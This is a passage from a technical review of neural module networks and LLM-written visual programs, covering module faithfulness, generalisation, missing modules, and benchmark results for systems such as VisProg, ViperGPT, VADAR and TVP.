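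A score of 0.47 is still only about half the maximum possible with the detector. Shortcuts are one cause, but `find` scored 0.71 on dogs and 0.05 on safety pins, so some low scores also reflect trouble recognising rare objects.

For text, Subramanian and colleagues marked the passage phrases that each module should attend to in 215 DROP questions. Their measure adds up, over the correct phrases *s*, the negative logarithm of the attention on each phrase:

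$$I = -\sum_{s} \log \sum_{j \in s} p_j$$

Lower scores are better, but a score of zero is usually impossible. If there are three touchdowns, a perfect `find` gives each a third of its attention and scores 3.3. A `find` that puts 0.98 of its attention on the longest and 0.01 on each of the others scores 9.2.

Supervising the outputs of `find-num` and `find-date` improved the average faithfulness score from 11.2 to 6.5 (lower is better) and raised accuracy slightly, from 65.3 to 65.7 F1. Removing the sorting and comparison modules made faithfulness worse (8.4), because `find` then had to do the sorting and comparison. One version trained without example programs included a module that takes the answer straight from the text. Removing this module improved faithfulness from 9.5 to 6.9 but, unlike the added supervision, lowered accuracy, from 63.5 to 60.8 F1.

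### Do faithful modules generalise better?

On images, Subramanian and colleagues found no such benefit. They tested three kinds of generalisation: from programs of up to seven modules to longer ones, from programs with one `filter` to programs with two or more, and from programs that never combine `filter` and `with-relation` (which keeps objects that stand in a given relation) to programs that do. The least faithful of the three systems tended to generalise best. However, they report no scores for these tests, and the most faithful system had a faithfulness score of only 0.47, so the results provide little evidence about modules that do what their names say.

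The result for text was very different. The model was trained on questions about maximums and "greater than", then tested on minimums and "less than", with the correct programs. Supervising the module outputs raised F1 from 32.3 to 78.3. The formulas for the largest and smallest number are fixed, so a `find` that returns every touchdown works for both. A `find` that takes the shortcut of returning only the longest touchdown does unusually badly on this test, because `find-min-num` then has nothing else to choose from.

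In *Paired Examples as Indirect Supervision in Latent Decision Models*, Gupta, Singh and colleagues (2021) trained `find` to give consistent outputs without labelling the correct ones. "What was the shortest field goal?" and "How many field goals were scored?" both contain `find[field goal]`, so their added loss penalises any difference between the module's outputs for the two questions. They also generated questions, such as "What were the field goals?", which need no answers because the loss only compares attention.

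The added loss improved faithfulness from 46.3 to 13.0 (lower is better) and F1 from 70.3 to 73.5. These faithfulness scores are on a different scale from those of the 2020 study. Gupta and colleagues then examined the shortcut on a smaller set of maximum, minimum and counting questions. Without the added loss, `find` did pick out the longest or shortest field goal itself, which hurt the counting questions. Pairing all three kinds of question raised F1 on counting from 36.2 to 58.8. Pairing only maximum and counting questions raised it to 43.0, because `find` could satisfy the loss by making the same mistake on both questions in a pair.

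They also tested the system on two kinds of program that they had kept out of training:

| Programs kept out of training | Source of test programs | Modules | Modules with paired loss | MTMSN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complex addition and subtraction | planner | 29.5 | 47.2 | 44.1 |
| Complex addition and subtraction | correct programs | 42.1 | 54.7 | – |
| Largest or smallest after `filter` | planner | 55.6 | 62.3 | 59.3 |
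| Largest or smallest after `filter` | correct programs | 59.7 | 71.5 | – |

The test sets are small, and the lead over MTMSN with the planner's programs could be due to chance. The gains over the plain modules are larger and remain when the programs are correct, so they don't come only from better planning.

These experiments support a link between faithfulness and generalisation in text, but they don't isolate the effect of faithfulness. The changes that made modules more faithful also gave them more to learn from, and that alone could have helped with new programs. Recombination may also require only that a module does the same thing in every layout, whatever its name, which is a weaker condition than faithfulness. The vector modules that did best on CLOSURE produce vectors that a person can't easily compare with a module's name.

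### Can people see when a module goes wrong?

The human study of Stack-NMN and MAC instead tested whether the visible steps make sense to people. Raters found Stack-NMN's steps clearer than MAC's, but were not much better at predicting whether its answers were right than whether MAC's were. Hu and colleagues hid the answers and used equal numbers of right and wrong ones, so guessing would score 50%. The 95% confidence interval around each system's result extends about seven points either way. Only the 62.5% for Stack-NMN without expert layouts is clearly above chance, and its interval overlaps with those for MAC and Stack-NMN with expert layouts. The interval widths imply about 200 judgements per system, too few to reliably detect differences of six or eight points.

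People were worst at predicting the failures of the version whose steps were rated clearest. Hu and colleagues suspect that training on expert layouts taught it to produce intuitive layouts that don't reflect how it actually solves the problem. That would be the kind of unfaithfulness Subramanian and colleagues later measured, and clarity ratings can't detect it.

### Tool calls in current vision-language models

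Many recent vision-language models can crop and enlarge part of an image while working out an answer. Cropping does roughly the same job as `find`, but it runs as ordinary code, so it always returns the region the model specified. The model can still specify the wrong region, or specify the right one and not use it.

*CodeV* (Hou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models crop the relevant part of an image. It used V*, a test that requires finding small objects in large photographs, and had GPT-4o judge whether any of a model's crops showed an object the question asked about. At least one crop did in 57% of DeepEyes's correct answers and 43% of Pixel-Reasoner's.

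Hou and colleagues blame training rewards that depend on the final answer or on whether the model used a tool at all. Their own model, CodeV, writes Python code to edit images, and its reward for an attempt τ has two parts:

$$R(\tau) = \lambda_{\text{acc}}\, r^{\text{acc}}(\tau) + \lambda_{\text{tool}}\, r^{\text{tool}}(\tau)$$

The answer part has a larger weight than the tool part, which is the average of a judge model's verdicts on whether each tool output helps answer the question. The judge receives the question and the output but not the model's reasoning or code. On V*, CodeV had the same accuracy as DeepEyes (84.8%), and about 80% of its correct answers had a relevant crop. On HRBench-8K, which has larger images, it answered 71.3% of the questions correctly, but only 13.3% both correctly and with a relevant crop.

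A relevant crop may still have no influence on the answer. Hou and colleagues replaced every crop with a random part of the image that didn't overlap it. CodeV's reasoning text changed in 82.7% of cases, but its final answer changed in only 8.9%, compared with 5.2% for DeepEyes and 1.0% for Pixel-Reasoner. CodeV often detected the wrong crop and switched to another way of answering. An unchanged answer therefore means that the crop wasn't necessary, but it doesn't prove that the model ignores its crops, because the model still has the whole image. *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2025) also found that swapping in wrong crops hardly changed the accuracy of DeepEyes and Pixel-Reasoner, whereas inserting mistakes into their written reasoning lowered it much more.

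Newer models depend more on their crops. Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026) ran the random-crop test on six open models in *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use*. On V*, DeepEyes stayed at about 83%, while Mini-o3 fell from 87.8% to 23.6% and Qwen3-VL-8B from 91.1% to 30.4%. Part of the drop occurred because the models often detected that the crop was wrong and requested new ones until they ran out of calls, as Mini-o3 did in 84.8% of its attempts. Forcing an answer at that point recovered some of the lost accuracy, but it stayed well below normal.

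Wang and colleagues measured the effect of single crops using the model's probability for the correct option minus its probability for the strongest wrong one. They compared this gap after the real crop with the gap after an irrelevant crop of the same shape. For DeepEyes, the real crop widened the gap by 0.412 on average and the irrelevant one by 0.359, so most of the gain came from making the call and little from the picture it returned.

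They then sorted each model's attempts on V*. In the table, "no effect" means no crop helped noticeably or the model was almost certain before the first crop. "Useful" means a crop helped and the model stopped early enough.

| Model | No effect | Useful | Accuracy gain from tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 72.8% | 7.9% | 0.0 points |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 58.6% | 24.1% | 4.4 points |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 70.7% | 20.9% | 6.9 points |
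| Mini-o3 | 34.6% | 45.0% | 5.5 points |

In the remaining attempts, the models made no call or kept making calls for too long. The useful attempts account for most of every gain, and for Qwen3-VL-8B they contributed 7.6 points, more than its net gain. Many of this model's calls had no effect because its confidence in the answer was already high. These calls were wasteful, but they aren't evidence that the model can't use a crop.

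In *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) followed two models through training with the crop tool. Most of the improvement also appeared when the models had no tool. Training mainly reduced the number of answers the tool spoiled, and did little to help the models correct their own mistakes with it.

These tests cover open models and mostly involve a single tool, apart from CodeV's image-editing code. The measurement of single crops requires probabilities that closed commercial models don't expose, so Wang and colleagues leave open whether their findings extend to those models.

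## What happens when a question needs a module that does not exist?

The tests of longer chains and new combinations used only steps that the modules already covered, but real questions often need others.

An inventory can be incomplete in several ways. On VQA, the first module networks of Andreas and colleagues had four module types. The 1,995 instances of these types, such as `attend[dog]`, formed 66,549 layouts. On SHAPES, eight instances formed 164 layouts.

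A missing module instance is the easiest gap to fill. If no training question mentions llamas, there is no `attend[llama]`, but training on some questions about llamas would add one without changing the design. End-to-End Module Networks later avoided most of this problem by using a single `find` module that takes a word vector as input.

A missing module type is harder to fix than a missing instance of an existing type. The VQA networks, for example, have no re-attend module, and more instances of the other types would not replace it. Andreas and colleagues write that other types would be easy to add, but someone has to notice the need and design the layers.

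Even with many types and instances, the modules are limited in what they can compute together. The 66,549 layouts are all trees of at most four modules. Each module in a tree runs once, and the question alone determines the tree, so a layout can't repeat a step for every shape in the picture or choose the next step based on a count.

### A question with no module

Johnson and colleagues give the example "What color is the object with a unique shape?". If a picture contains two cubes, three spheres and one purple cylinder, the answer is purple, but their inventory has no function for finding an object whose shape occurs only once.

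The planner still writes a program, and any program it writes will run. Johnson and colleagues found that their planner often produced a reasonable approximation when CLEVR's functions couldn't express a question, but that the system often failed when no good approximation existed. For the unique shape, an approximation might be:

```
query_color(unique(filter_shape[cylinder](scene)))
```

This returns "purple" for the picture above and the wrong object's colour for a picture with two cubes, three cylinders and one sphere. The planner can't switch to spheres for the second picture because it writes the program from the question alone. In training, the program would earn a reward whenever the cylinder was the odd one out, so the planner could learn to keep writing it.

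Johnson and colleagues suggest a loop that goes through the shapes, counts the objects of each, and stops when the count is one:

```
for shape in [cube, sphere, cylinder]:
    group = filter_shape[shape](scene)
    if count(group) == 1:
        return query_color(unique(group))
```

For the first picture, the counts are two, three and one, so the loop returns the cylinder's colour. The inventory already contains every function inside the loop, and only the loop and the test are new. With enough control flow of this kind, the modules would be Turing-complete, so they could express any computation. Johnson and colleagues point out that no one would then need to train new modules to express a program. However, their `count` module outputs a grid of features, not a number, so the test would need a way to get the number out of the grid.

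However, control flow can't make up for a missing visual skill. Answering "What shape is reflecting in the large cube?" requires a module that recognises reflections, and no combination of CLEVR's functions can recognise them.

Adding a module by hand is simple in this system because every module has one of two generic designs. Johnson and colleagues called it an open problem to identify and learn new modules automatically without example programs, and another to learn programs with loops from limited supervision.

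### Questions written by people

Johnson and colleagues also collected CLEVR-Humans, a dataset that shows how much these gaps matter. They showed crowd workers CLEVR images and had them think up questions that a smart robot would struggle with. The answers had to be ones CLEVR already uses. Three other workers answered each question, and the researchers removed those that most of them got wrong. This left 17,817 training, 7,202 validation and 7,145 test questions.

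Most of the scores below come from the comparison by Hudson and Manning. The Stack-NMN score comes from a reimplementation in *Structure Learning for Neural Module Networks* (Pahuja, Fu and colleagues, 2019). Two others come from *MDETR* (2021), which introduces a transformer that locates the objects a text mentions. The "before" scores were measured after training on CLEVR alone, and the "after" scores after further training on the human questions.

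| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM without the image | 27.5% | 36.5% |
| Attention, no layout | 50.4% | 57.6% |
| Johnson and colleagues' module network | 54.0% | 66.6% |
| Exact executor of Yi and colleagues | – | 67.8% |
| Stack-NMN | – | 68.1% |
| FiLM | 56.6% | 75.9% |
| MAC | 57.4% | 81.5% |
| MDETR | 59.9% | 81.7% |

Before the extra training, the module network was about three points behind FiLM and MAC. The training added 12.6 points to its score, 19.3 to FiLM's and 24.1 to MAC's. Perez and colleagues take FiLM's lead as some evidence against a fixed module inventory, since FiLM can adjust its existing feature maps in new ways to handle new concepts.

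Hudson and Manning examined MAC's mistakes. About half involved skills that CLEVR's training questions don't teach:

- physical properties, such as shadows, reflections and whether a ball can balance on another;
- relative distances, such as which sphere is closest to something;
- relative amounts, such as whether half the items have some property;
- what a group of objects has in common;
- negative questions, such as how many items do not have a property.

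MAC got 18.5% of the test questions wrong, so questions that need these skills account for about nine of those percentage points. Another fifth of the errors, or nearly four points, came from faulty or ambiguous questions, such as one that called a cyan object blue. MAC also misinterpreted some new words, such as "caramel", which it treated as yellow instead of brown, and its counts were off by one for some pictures.

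Missing skills therefore hurt MAC too, although it has no module inventory. But it answered some questions that needed them, including "What color is the object that is a different size?", which is close to the unique-shape question. Single examples like this are weak evidence because a model can guess, and the LSTM that never receives the image gets 36.5% right. *VQA with no questions-answers training* (2018) also points out that accuracy gives a system no credit for indicating that it can't answer, so a module network that reported a missing module would score no better than one that ran the wrong program.

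### What else could explain the gap?

The module network's modules learned nothing from the human questions because Johnson and colleagues fine-tuned only the planner. They had too little data to retrain the modules safely. Perez and colleagues similarly froze FiLM's visual layers and fine-tuned only the part that processes the question, so freezing alone can't explain why FiLM did nine points better. Freezing may explain some of MAC's further lead, since Hudson and Manning don't mention freezing any part of MAC.

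The training signal is another possible explanation. FiLM's question network outputs continuous numbers, so backpropagation can adjust them after every answer. The planner had no example programs for the human questions and had to learn from rewards. But Stack-NMN also learns by backpropagation and scored only 68.1%.

Inaccurate modules don't seem to be the main cause either. Yi and colleagues ran CLEVR's functions as exact code and scored only about one point higher than the learned modules. The three systems have very different planners and modules but score within 1.5 points of one another, which is consistent with their similar inventories limiting performance. The evidence isn't conclusive, because Stack-NMN was also weaker on CLEVR itself (91.4% in the reimplementation) and none of these studies reports separate scores for the human questions that CLEVR's functions can express. If the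 module network matched MAC on those questions and fell behind on the rest, the inventory would be the cause.

### Building a module from a description

In *Meta Module Network for Compositional Visual Reasoning*, Chen, Gan and colleagues (2019) tried to make new functions available without training a module for each one. In their version, GQA, a dataset of questions about real photographs, needs 48 functions, compared with 25 for CLEVR. If each function has its own module, the network grows with the number of functions, and a function that never occurs in training has no trained weights.

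Their system has one general network, the meta module, which receives a short description of the function it should carry out. They call this description a recipe. The recipe for keeping only pink things is:

```
Function: filter    Type: color    Attribute: pink
```

A small network turns the recipe into a vector *r*. The meta module first uses *r* to attend to the outputs *ô* of the earlier steps that this step depends on, then uses the result to attend to the image regions *V*:

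$$o(f) = g_v\big(g_d(r_f,\ \hat o_{1:K}),\ V\big)$$

The output is a single vector. Every function uses the same weights, so recipes with *K* slots and *N* possible values per slot can describe up to *N*ᴷ functions without making the network larger. In this respect the meta module resembles the vector modules that did well on CLOSURE.

Training needs a lot of labels. Exact code runs GQA's programs on the dataset's record of each photograph's objects and relations to find the correct object at every step, and the system converts the result into a distribution γ over the image regions. The meta module predicts its own distribution γ̂, and the training loss penalises the difference:

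$$L = -\log p(a \mid P, Q, R) + \eta \sum_{i=1}^{L-1} \mathrm{KL}(\gamma_i \,\|\, \hat\gamma_i)$$

The first term is the usual loss for the answer *a*, given the program *P*, question *Q* and image regions *R*. KL measures how far one distribution is from another, and η sets the weight of this extra supervision.

On GQA's test set, the meta module network scored 60.83%, compared with 57.96% for MCAN, an attention model without programs, 55.70% for a module network with separate modules, and 54.06% for MAC. Most of the lead over MCAN seems to come from the extra labels used to supervise the network's steps. On GQA's development set, MCAN scored 57.4%, while the meta module network scored 58.1% without this supervision and 60.4% with it.

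To test new functions, Chen and colleagues removed every training question that used any of four functions, then measured accuracy on those functions:

| Function kept out of training | Separate modules | Meta module, function never seen | Meta module, function in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| `verify_shape` | 50% | 61% | 74% |
| `choose_name` | 50% | 62% | 79% |
| `filter_location` | 50% | 77% | 86% |
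| `relate_name` | 5% | 23% | 49% |

The separate modules perform at chance because their weights for these functions are still random. The meta module closes about three quarters of the gap between chance and fully trained performance on `filter_location`, and between 40% and 46% of it on the other three functions.

These functions are new only as combinations, since the network had already trained on `verify_size` and `filter_shape`, which contain both halves of `verify_shape`. The experiment therefore tests recombining familiar parts of a recipe more than it tests a new skill. A recipe for reflections would contain a word that the network had never connected to anything in a picture. The planner must also call the new function at the right time, and Chen and colleagues give no separate score for that.

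### New words and loops

Some later systems take their module names from language. In *What's Left?* (2023), a language model translates the question into a logical formula, and the system creates a trainable module for each concept the formula mentions. No one has to list the concepts in advance, but each module still has to learn from examples. Kamali, Barezi and Kordjamshidi (2024), in *NeSyCoCo*, replace these separate modules with one network that receives an object's features *E*ₒ and a pretrained vector *E*_w for the word:

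$$\alpha = \sigma\big(\mathrm{FFN}([E_o;\, E_w])\big)$$

FFN is a small feed-forward network, σ is the sigmoid, and α is a score between 0 and 1 for how well the word fits the object. Words with similar meanings have similar vectors, so a new word like "scarlet" could get roughly the same scores as "red". Kamali and colleagues report high accuracy on a version of CLEVR that uses new words for similar concepts.

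That didn't help with questions written by people. *NePTune* (Kamali and Kordjamshidi, 2025) lists scores on CLEVR-Humans of 56.1% for NeSyCoCo and 56.7% for the 2023 system with separate modules. Both scores are close to those of FiLM and MAC before fine-tuning, so they probably come from training on CLEVR alone.

*NePTune* also provides a late test of the loops that Johnson and colleagues proposed in 2017. In this system, a language model writes a Python program, which can contain loops and conditions, and a pretrained vision-language model judges whether a concept applies to an object. Kamali and Kordjamshidi added these parts one at a time:

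| System | CLEVR-Humans |
|---|---|
| Logical formulas, concepts learned on CLEVR | 56.12% |
| Logical formulas, concepts from the vision-language model | 68.48% |
| Python programs, concepts from the vision-language model | 87.67% |

The switch to Python gave the larger gain, 19 points, but loops may have had little to do with it. In a separate check on 500 questions, NeSyCoCo's formulas ran without an error only 70% of the time, while NePTune's Python programs did so 97% of the time. If a crash counts as a wrong answer, fewer crashes could explain the whole gain. The vision-language model also scored 85.95% without any program, so the full system added less than two points, and we can no longer learn much about missing modules from its score.

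### Learning and adding modules during training

Pahuja and colleagues kept the number of modules fixed but let training determine what each one does. Their modules consist of nodes that mix six simple operations on two inputs:

$$O(x_1, x_2) = \alpha_1 \min(x_1, x_2) + \alpha_2 \max(x_1, x_2) + \alpha_3 (x_1 + x_2) + \alpha_4 (x_1 \odot x_2) + \alpha_5 x_1 + \alpha_6 x_2$$

The weights α are positive and add up to one. If two attention maps give a cell 0.9 and 0.2, a node with all its weight on the minimum outputs 0.2 and works like `and`, while a node with all its weight on the maximum outputs 0.9 and works like `or`. Training alternates between adjusting the modules' ordinary weights on training questions and adjusting the α values on validation questions.

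With nine modules, this system scored 89.88% on CLEVR and 66.35% on CLEVR-Humans, compared with 91.41% and 68.06% for Stack-NMN, which uses hand-designed modules. Versions with 11 and 14 modules did slightly better on CLEVR but slightly worse on CLEVR-Humans (65.68% and 65.86%). Extra modules don't help with the human questions if training on CLEVR teaches them no new skill.

Other methods learn to choose modules but don't create new ones. *Graph-based Heuristic Search for Module Selection Procedure in Neural Module Network* (2020) trains a module network from questions, images and answers, without example programs, but it searches only for programs built from existing modules.

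Adding modules later is more common in continual learning, where a network learns one task after another without forgetting the earlier ones. In *Visual Reasoning by Progressive Module Networks* (2018), each new task gets a module that can call the modules for simpler tasks, so a counting module can use the output of a classification module. People still choose the tasks and decide which are simpler. *Continual Learning via Local Module Composition* (2021) adds modules layer by layer as tasks arrive. It first trains each new module to produce outputs in the form that the modules above it already take as input. This matters because, on CLOSURE, some modules failed when their inputs came from modules they had not been combined with in training.

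Recent systems also decide for themselves when to add a module. In *Modular Continual Learning via Zero-Leakage Reconstruction Routing and Autonomous Task Discovery* (2026), every expert module has a router, a small network that compresses its input and tries to reconstruct it. A router reconstructs familiar inputs well and unfamiliar ones badly. For new input features *h*, the system finds the smallest reconstruction error ε among the routers and compares it with a threshold τ:

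$$S = \min_j \epsilon_j(h), \qquad \tau_j = \mu_j + \max(3\sigma_j,\ m)$$

Here μ and σ are the average and spread of router *j*'s errors on familiar data, and *m* is a minimum margin. Suppose, with invented numbers, that μ is 0.10, σ is 0.01 and *m* is 0.05, so the threshold is 0.15. A batch with an error of 0.12 counts as familiar, and one with an error of 0.30 gets a new expert and router. Without the margin, tiny differences could lead to hundreds of redundant modules.

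*DIMoE-Adapters* (2026) instead uses training behaviour as the signal. It makes a slightly altered copy of any frequently used expert whose gradients are unusually erratic, and deletes experts that are rarely active and contribute little. *CLARE* (2026) adds small modules to a pretrained robot controller as new tasks arrive, and trains only those modules.

These signals wouldn't necessarily detect a missing reasoning step. The unique-shape question has an ordinary CLEVR picture and mostly familiar words, so a router may not flag it as new even though its program needs an operation that doesn't exist. The new modules also serve a kind of input or a task, while a module network needs a named step that its planner can use in many different layouts.

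*Compositional meta-learning through probabilistic task inference* (2025) comes closer to the problem that Johnson and colleagues left open. It trains a set of modules together with a network that learns how tasks combine them. In two abstract domains, the system recovered the modules that had generated the tasks. It then solved new tasks from little experience by inferring which modules to combine, without changing any weights. But this inference can only recombine modules the system has already learned, so a task that needs a new module would require more training.

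## Do programs written by language models remove the limits?

Module networks needed a great deal of training for both the planner and the modules. Large language models trained on code can already write programs, and pretrained vision models can find objects and answer simple questions. In late 2022, researchers began to combine the two without further training.

### A visual program, line by line

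*Visual Programming* (Gupta and Kembhavi, 2022) describes VisProg, which, like a module network, has a planner, modules and an execution engine. The planner is GPT-3, a general language model. Its prompt contains a couple of dozen questions with handwritten programs, followed by the new question, and GPT-3 continues the pattern by writing a program for it. An interpreter runs the program line by line and stores each result under a name so that later lines can use it.

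One of the handwritten programs answers "What color is the curtain that is to the right of the mirror?". It has four lines:

1. `BOX0=Loc(image=IMAGE, object='mirror')` runs OWL-ViT, a pretrained object detector that accepts any object name, and stores the box it draws around the mirror.
2. `IMAGE0=CropRight(image=IMAGE, bbox=BOX0)` cuts out the part of the picture to the right of that box. This is ordinary image-processing code.
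3. `ANSWER0=Vqa(image=IMAGE0, question='What color is the curtain?')` gives the cropped picture and a shorter question to ViLT, a pretrained visual question answering model.
4. `RESULT=ANSWER0` returns ViLT's answer.

The same question would take seven steps in the style of CLEVR's functions. Here the third line finds the curtain and names its colour in a single call. The program is shorter because one of its steps is an end-to-end model, and a person can inspect that step's input and output but not how it works.

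VisProg has 20 modules, nine of which are used for GQA, the dataset of questions about photographs. On a subset of GQA, VisProg scored 50.5% with a majority vote over five programs per question and 48.2% with a single program from a randomly chosen prompt. ViLT alone scored 47.8%. On NLVR2, the true-or-false task about pairs of photographs, VisProg scored 62.4% and a version of ViLT trained for the task scored 76.3%. VisProg had no training on image pairs. It used ViLT to answer questions about each picture separately and combined the answers with a line of Python.

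### Python instead of a module language

VisProg's programs are lists of module calls. *ViperGPT* (Surís, Menon and Vondrick, 2023) lets the language model write unrestricted Python. Its planner is Codex, a version of GPT-3 trained on code. The prompt gives each available function's name, inputs and outputs, with a short explanation and some examples. It omits the functions' code, so someone can replace a vision model without changing the planner.

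For "How many muffins can each kid have for it to be fair?", Codex wrote a program that calls `find("muffin")` and `find("kid")` and then returns:

```
str(len(muffin_patches) // len(kid_patches))
```

With eight muffins and two children, the answer is 4. Codex had no function for fairness, so it had to express the idea as a division. The division is exact, but the counts come from a detector, so if `find` misses one muffin, the program computes 7 // 2 and returns 3.

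Python also provides the loops and conditions that Johnson and colleagues had wanted for their module network. To find a drink with no alcohol, ViperGPT's program goes through the drinks one by one, identifies each with a vision model, queries GPT-3 about whether it contains alcohol, and stops at the first "no".

Without any training on the tasks, ViperGPT scored 48.1% on GQA, compared with 44.7% for BLIP-2 alone, the model it calls to answer simple questions about a picture. On RefCOCO, where a system has to locate the object that a phrase describes, ViperGPT scored 72.0%, compared with 55.0% for GLIP, the object detector it uses. Systems trained for these tasks scored much higher, up to 72.1% on GQA and 94.0% on RefCOCO.

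### What went away and what stayed

Surís and colleagues deliberately abandoned joint training, arguing that learning the modules together with the planner made training harder and often failed to produce modules with distinct functions. They cite the SQOOP experiments and the study of module-wise faithfulness as evidence. VisProg and ViperGPT combine vision models that are already trained for their tasks, so `find` cannot take over the work of `filter`.

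Gupta and Kembhavi also used less layout supervision. They wrote 31 programs for GQA, far fewer than Yi and colleagues or Johnson and colleagues needed for CLEVR, and did not use reinforcement learning.

The list of functions was still fixed, since people chose the 20 modules of VisProg and wrote the interface of ViperGPT. But a function such as `Vqa` accepts any question, unlike CLEVR's `filter_shape`. If a question is about reflections and no module recognises them, the planner can pass the question to the general vision model. The answer is then only as good as that model, but the system doesn't have to replace the question with a different one, which is what the CLEVR planner did.

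Surís and colleagues say that their approach guarantees faithfulness by construction. That is true of the arithmetic and the order of the steps, but not of every function name, because people can give a function a name that doesn't fit what it does. VisProg's function for "behind", for example, crops the part of the picture above an object, which is wrong for many scenes. The mismatch here comes from handwritten code instead of training.

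### Writing new functions

Marsili, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Agentic AI for Spatial Reasoning with a Dynamic API*, remove the fixed list of functions. Their system, VADAR, starts with a few basic ones, which locate an object, measure its size in the picture, estimate its depth, answer a question about it, and check whether two boxes show the same object. GPT-4o then extends the list in several roles:

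- The signature agent reads 15 questions, without their answers, and proposes functions that would help with questions of that kind, such as `is_behind`. It writes only their names, inputs and descriptions.
- The implementation agent writes the Python code for each function and may use the other proposed functions in it.
- The test agent, an ordinary Python interpreter, runs the new function on placeholder inputs. If the code crashes, the implementation agent tries again. If the code calls a function that doesn't exist yet, the implementation agent writes that one first.
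- The program agent writes a program for each question using the finished list, and gets up to five more attempts if the program crashes.

The test catches only crashes. A function that sorts objects from far to near instead of near to far would pass, and every program that used the function would be wrong in the same way.

Marsili and colleagues tested VADAR on 1,155 CLEVR questions and on Omni3D-Bench, their own set of about 500 questions about sizes and distances in photographs. A typical question is how tall a table is if a chair is 6 metres tall.

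| System | CLEVR | Omni3D-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| VisProg | 31.2% | 13.5% |
| ViperGPT | 26.2% | 26.7% |
| VADAR | 53.6% | 40.4% |
| GPT-4o, answering directly | 58.4% | 42.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, answering directly | 58.9% | 32.2% |

VADAR did far better than the two systems with fixed functions, although ViperGPT ran on the older GPT-3.5, with which it performed better. VADAR didn't beat GPT-4o, which is both its planner and one of its modules. The gap on Omni3D-Bench is only 2.5 points, and the supplement to *Visual Agentic AI for Spatial Reasoning with a Dynamic API* gives a standard deviation of 1.8 points between VADAR's runs. All of these scores are far below the 97–99% that trained module networks and MAC had reached on CLEVR by 2018.

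The evidence that the new functions help is weaker than the evidence for the main results. On 100 CLEVR questions, the full system scored 66.7% and a version that writes programs without first building a list of functions scored 60.7%, a difference of six questions.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Transductive Visual Programming*, found that when functions were written first in this way, programs rarely used them, and 94.2% still relied on the basic ones. Their system, TVP, instead solves questions with the basic functions first, stores the good programs, groups similar ones and turns the code they share into a new function. After several programs have computed the ratio of two objects' heights, for example, it creates `compute_3d_ratio`. It then rewrites the old programs to use the new function, which has to run without an error in all of them. A vision-language model judges any answers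 that change.

TVP scored 33.3% on Omni3D-Bench, compared with 29.9% for VADAR and 27.2% for GPT-4o. These scores are lower than those in the table above because Wu and colleagues count a decimal answer as correct only if it is within 10% of the true value. Their published percentages are consistent with a test of 270 questions with decimal answers and 231 others. On that split, TVP would have answered 52 of the decimal questions correctly and GPT-4o 22, while on the others TVP would have answered 115 correctly and GPT-4o 114. Almost all of TVP's advantage over GPT-4o therefore comes from measuring and calculating.

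The new functions account for only part of that advantage. A version of TVP that kept the stored example programs but never created a function scored 31.7%, answering eight fewer questions correctly than the full system. Good examples for the planner mattered about as much as new functions.

The new functions in VADAR and TVP also all call the same few vision models, so they can't add a visual skill that those models lack, just as the loops proposed for CLEVR can't.

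### Wrong programs or wrong module outputs?

Since the planner and the modules are separate, an experimenter can replace the vision models with perfect ones. Marsili and colleagues did this on CLEVR by running each program on the true description of the scene. Any remaining error must come from the program. The difference between this score and the score with the real vision models shows how much accuracy is lost to vision errors.

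| System | Accuracy | Accuracy with perfect vision | Lost to wrong programs | Lost to vision models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViperGPT | 26.2% | 42.6% | 57.4 points | 16.4 points |
| VisProg | 31.2% | 39.9% | 60.1 points | 8.7 points |
| VADAR | 53.6% | 83.0% | 17.0 points | 29.4 points |

ViperGPT and VisProg mostly failed because their programs were wrong, while VADAR mostly failed because its correct programs ran on faulty information. The table probably understates the number of wrong programs, because some of them give the right answer by luck. When people checked VADAR's programs by hand on about 50 questions from Omni3D-Bench, 94.4% were correct.

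Marsili and colleagues saw ViperGPT write wrong programs that left out large parts of a question, much as Johnson and colleagues' planner had done on long CLEVR questions. When a question was complicated, both older systems often skipped the program and passed the whole question to a general vision model.

VisProg's planner did much better on GQA, whose questions are simpler. Gupta and Kembhavi inspected about 100 examples from each task and found wrong programs in 16% of the GQA examples, still the most common cause of errors on that task. They estimated that a better question answering model could add up to 24 points on NLVR2, so the vision model was the larger problem there.

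*A Vision-Language Agent System for Compositional Reasoning* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) separates errors that stop a program from errors that don't. A language model sometimes calls a module that doesn't exist, which the interpreter detects immediately. Logical errors are harder to detect. For "Do both the people have the same gender", GPT-3.5 wrote a program that located the people, cropped the picture, queried the person's gender twice and compared the answers. But the crop function uses only the first box in the list, so both queries were about the same girl, and the comparison would return "yes" for any picture. The paper's system, VLAgent, checks programs before running them, and it rewrote this one to crop both people.

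Some functions also hide failures. In VLAgent, the crop function returns the original picture if the detector finds nothing. The program then continues as if it had found the object, and the failure is visible only in the intermediate results.

### Does accuracy fall as programs get longer?

None of these studies plots accuracy against the number of steps in a program, so the evidence is indirect. Marsili and colleagues report that VADAR often struggles with questions that need five or more inference steps, such as whether there is a brown object in front of a yellow cylinder, which is to the right of a cube, which is behind a purple block. Questions like this are routine in CLEVR, and a planner trained on CLEVR's programs handles them well. To fix this, Marsili and colleagues suggest better prompting and letting the planner see the picture.

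VisProg's program errors rise from 16% on GQA to at least 60% on CLEVR. This also suggests that longer reasoning chains lead to more errors, since most GQA questions need only two or three steps. But CLEVR also asks about positions in depth, which VisProg's functions handle badly, so length isn't the only difference between the two datasets.

Longer programs also give the vision models more chances to fail. VADAR's accuracy on CLEVR is 53.6%, about 65% of the 83.0% its programs would achieve with perfect vision. If errors compound, five calls to vision models, each right about 92% of the time, would be enough to cause that loss.

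### Programs that respond to the picture

VisProg, ViperGPT and VADAR write the whole program from the question before any vision model processes the image. A Python program can contain conditions, but the planner has to anticipate the problems they will handle. *Geometrically Constrained Agent for Spatial Reasoning* (2026) makes the related criticism that, in tool-using systems generally, exact tools constrain the final calculation but not the plan. A model can therefore compute a precise answer from a plan that makes no geometric sense.

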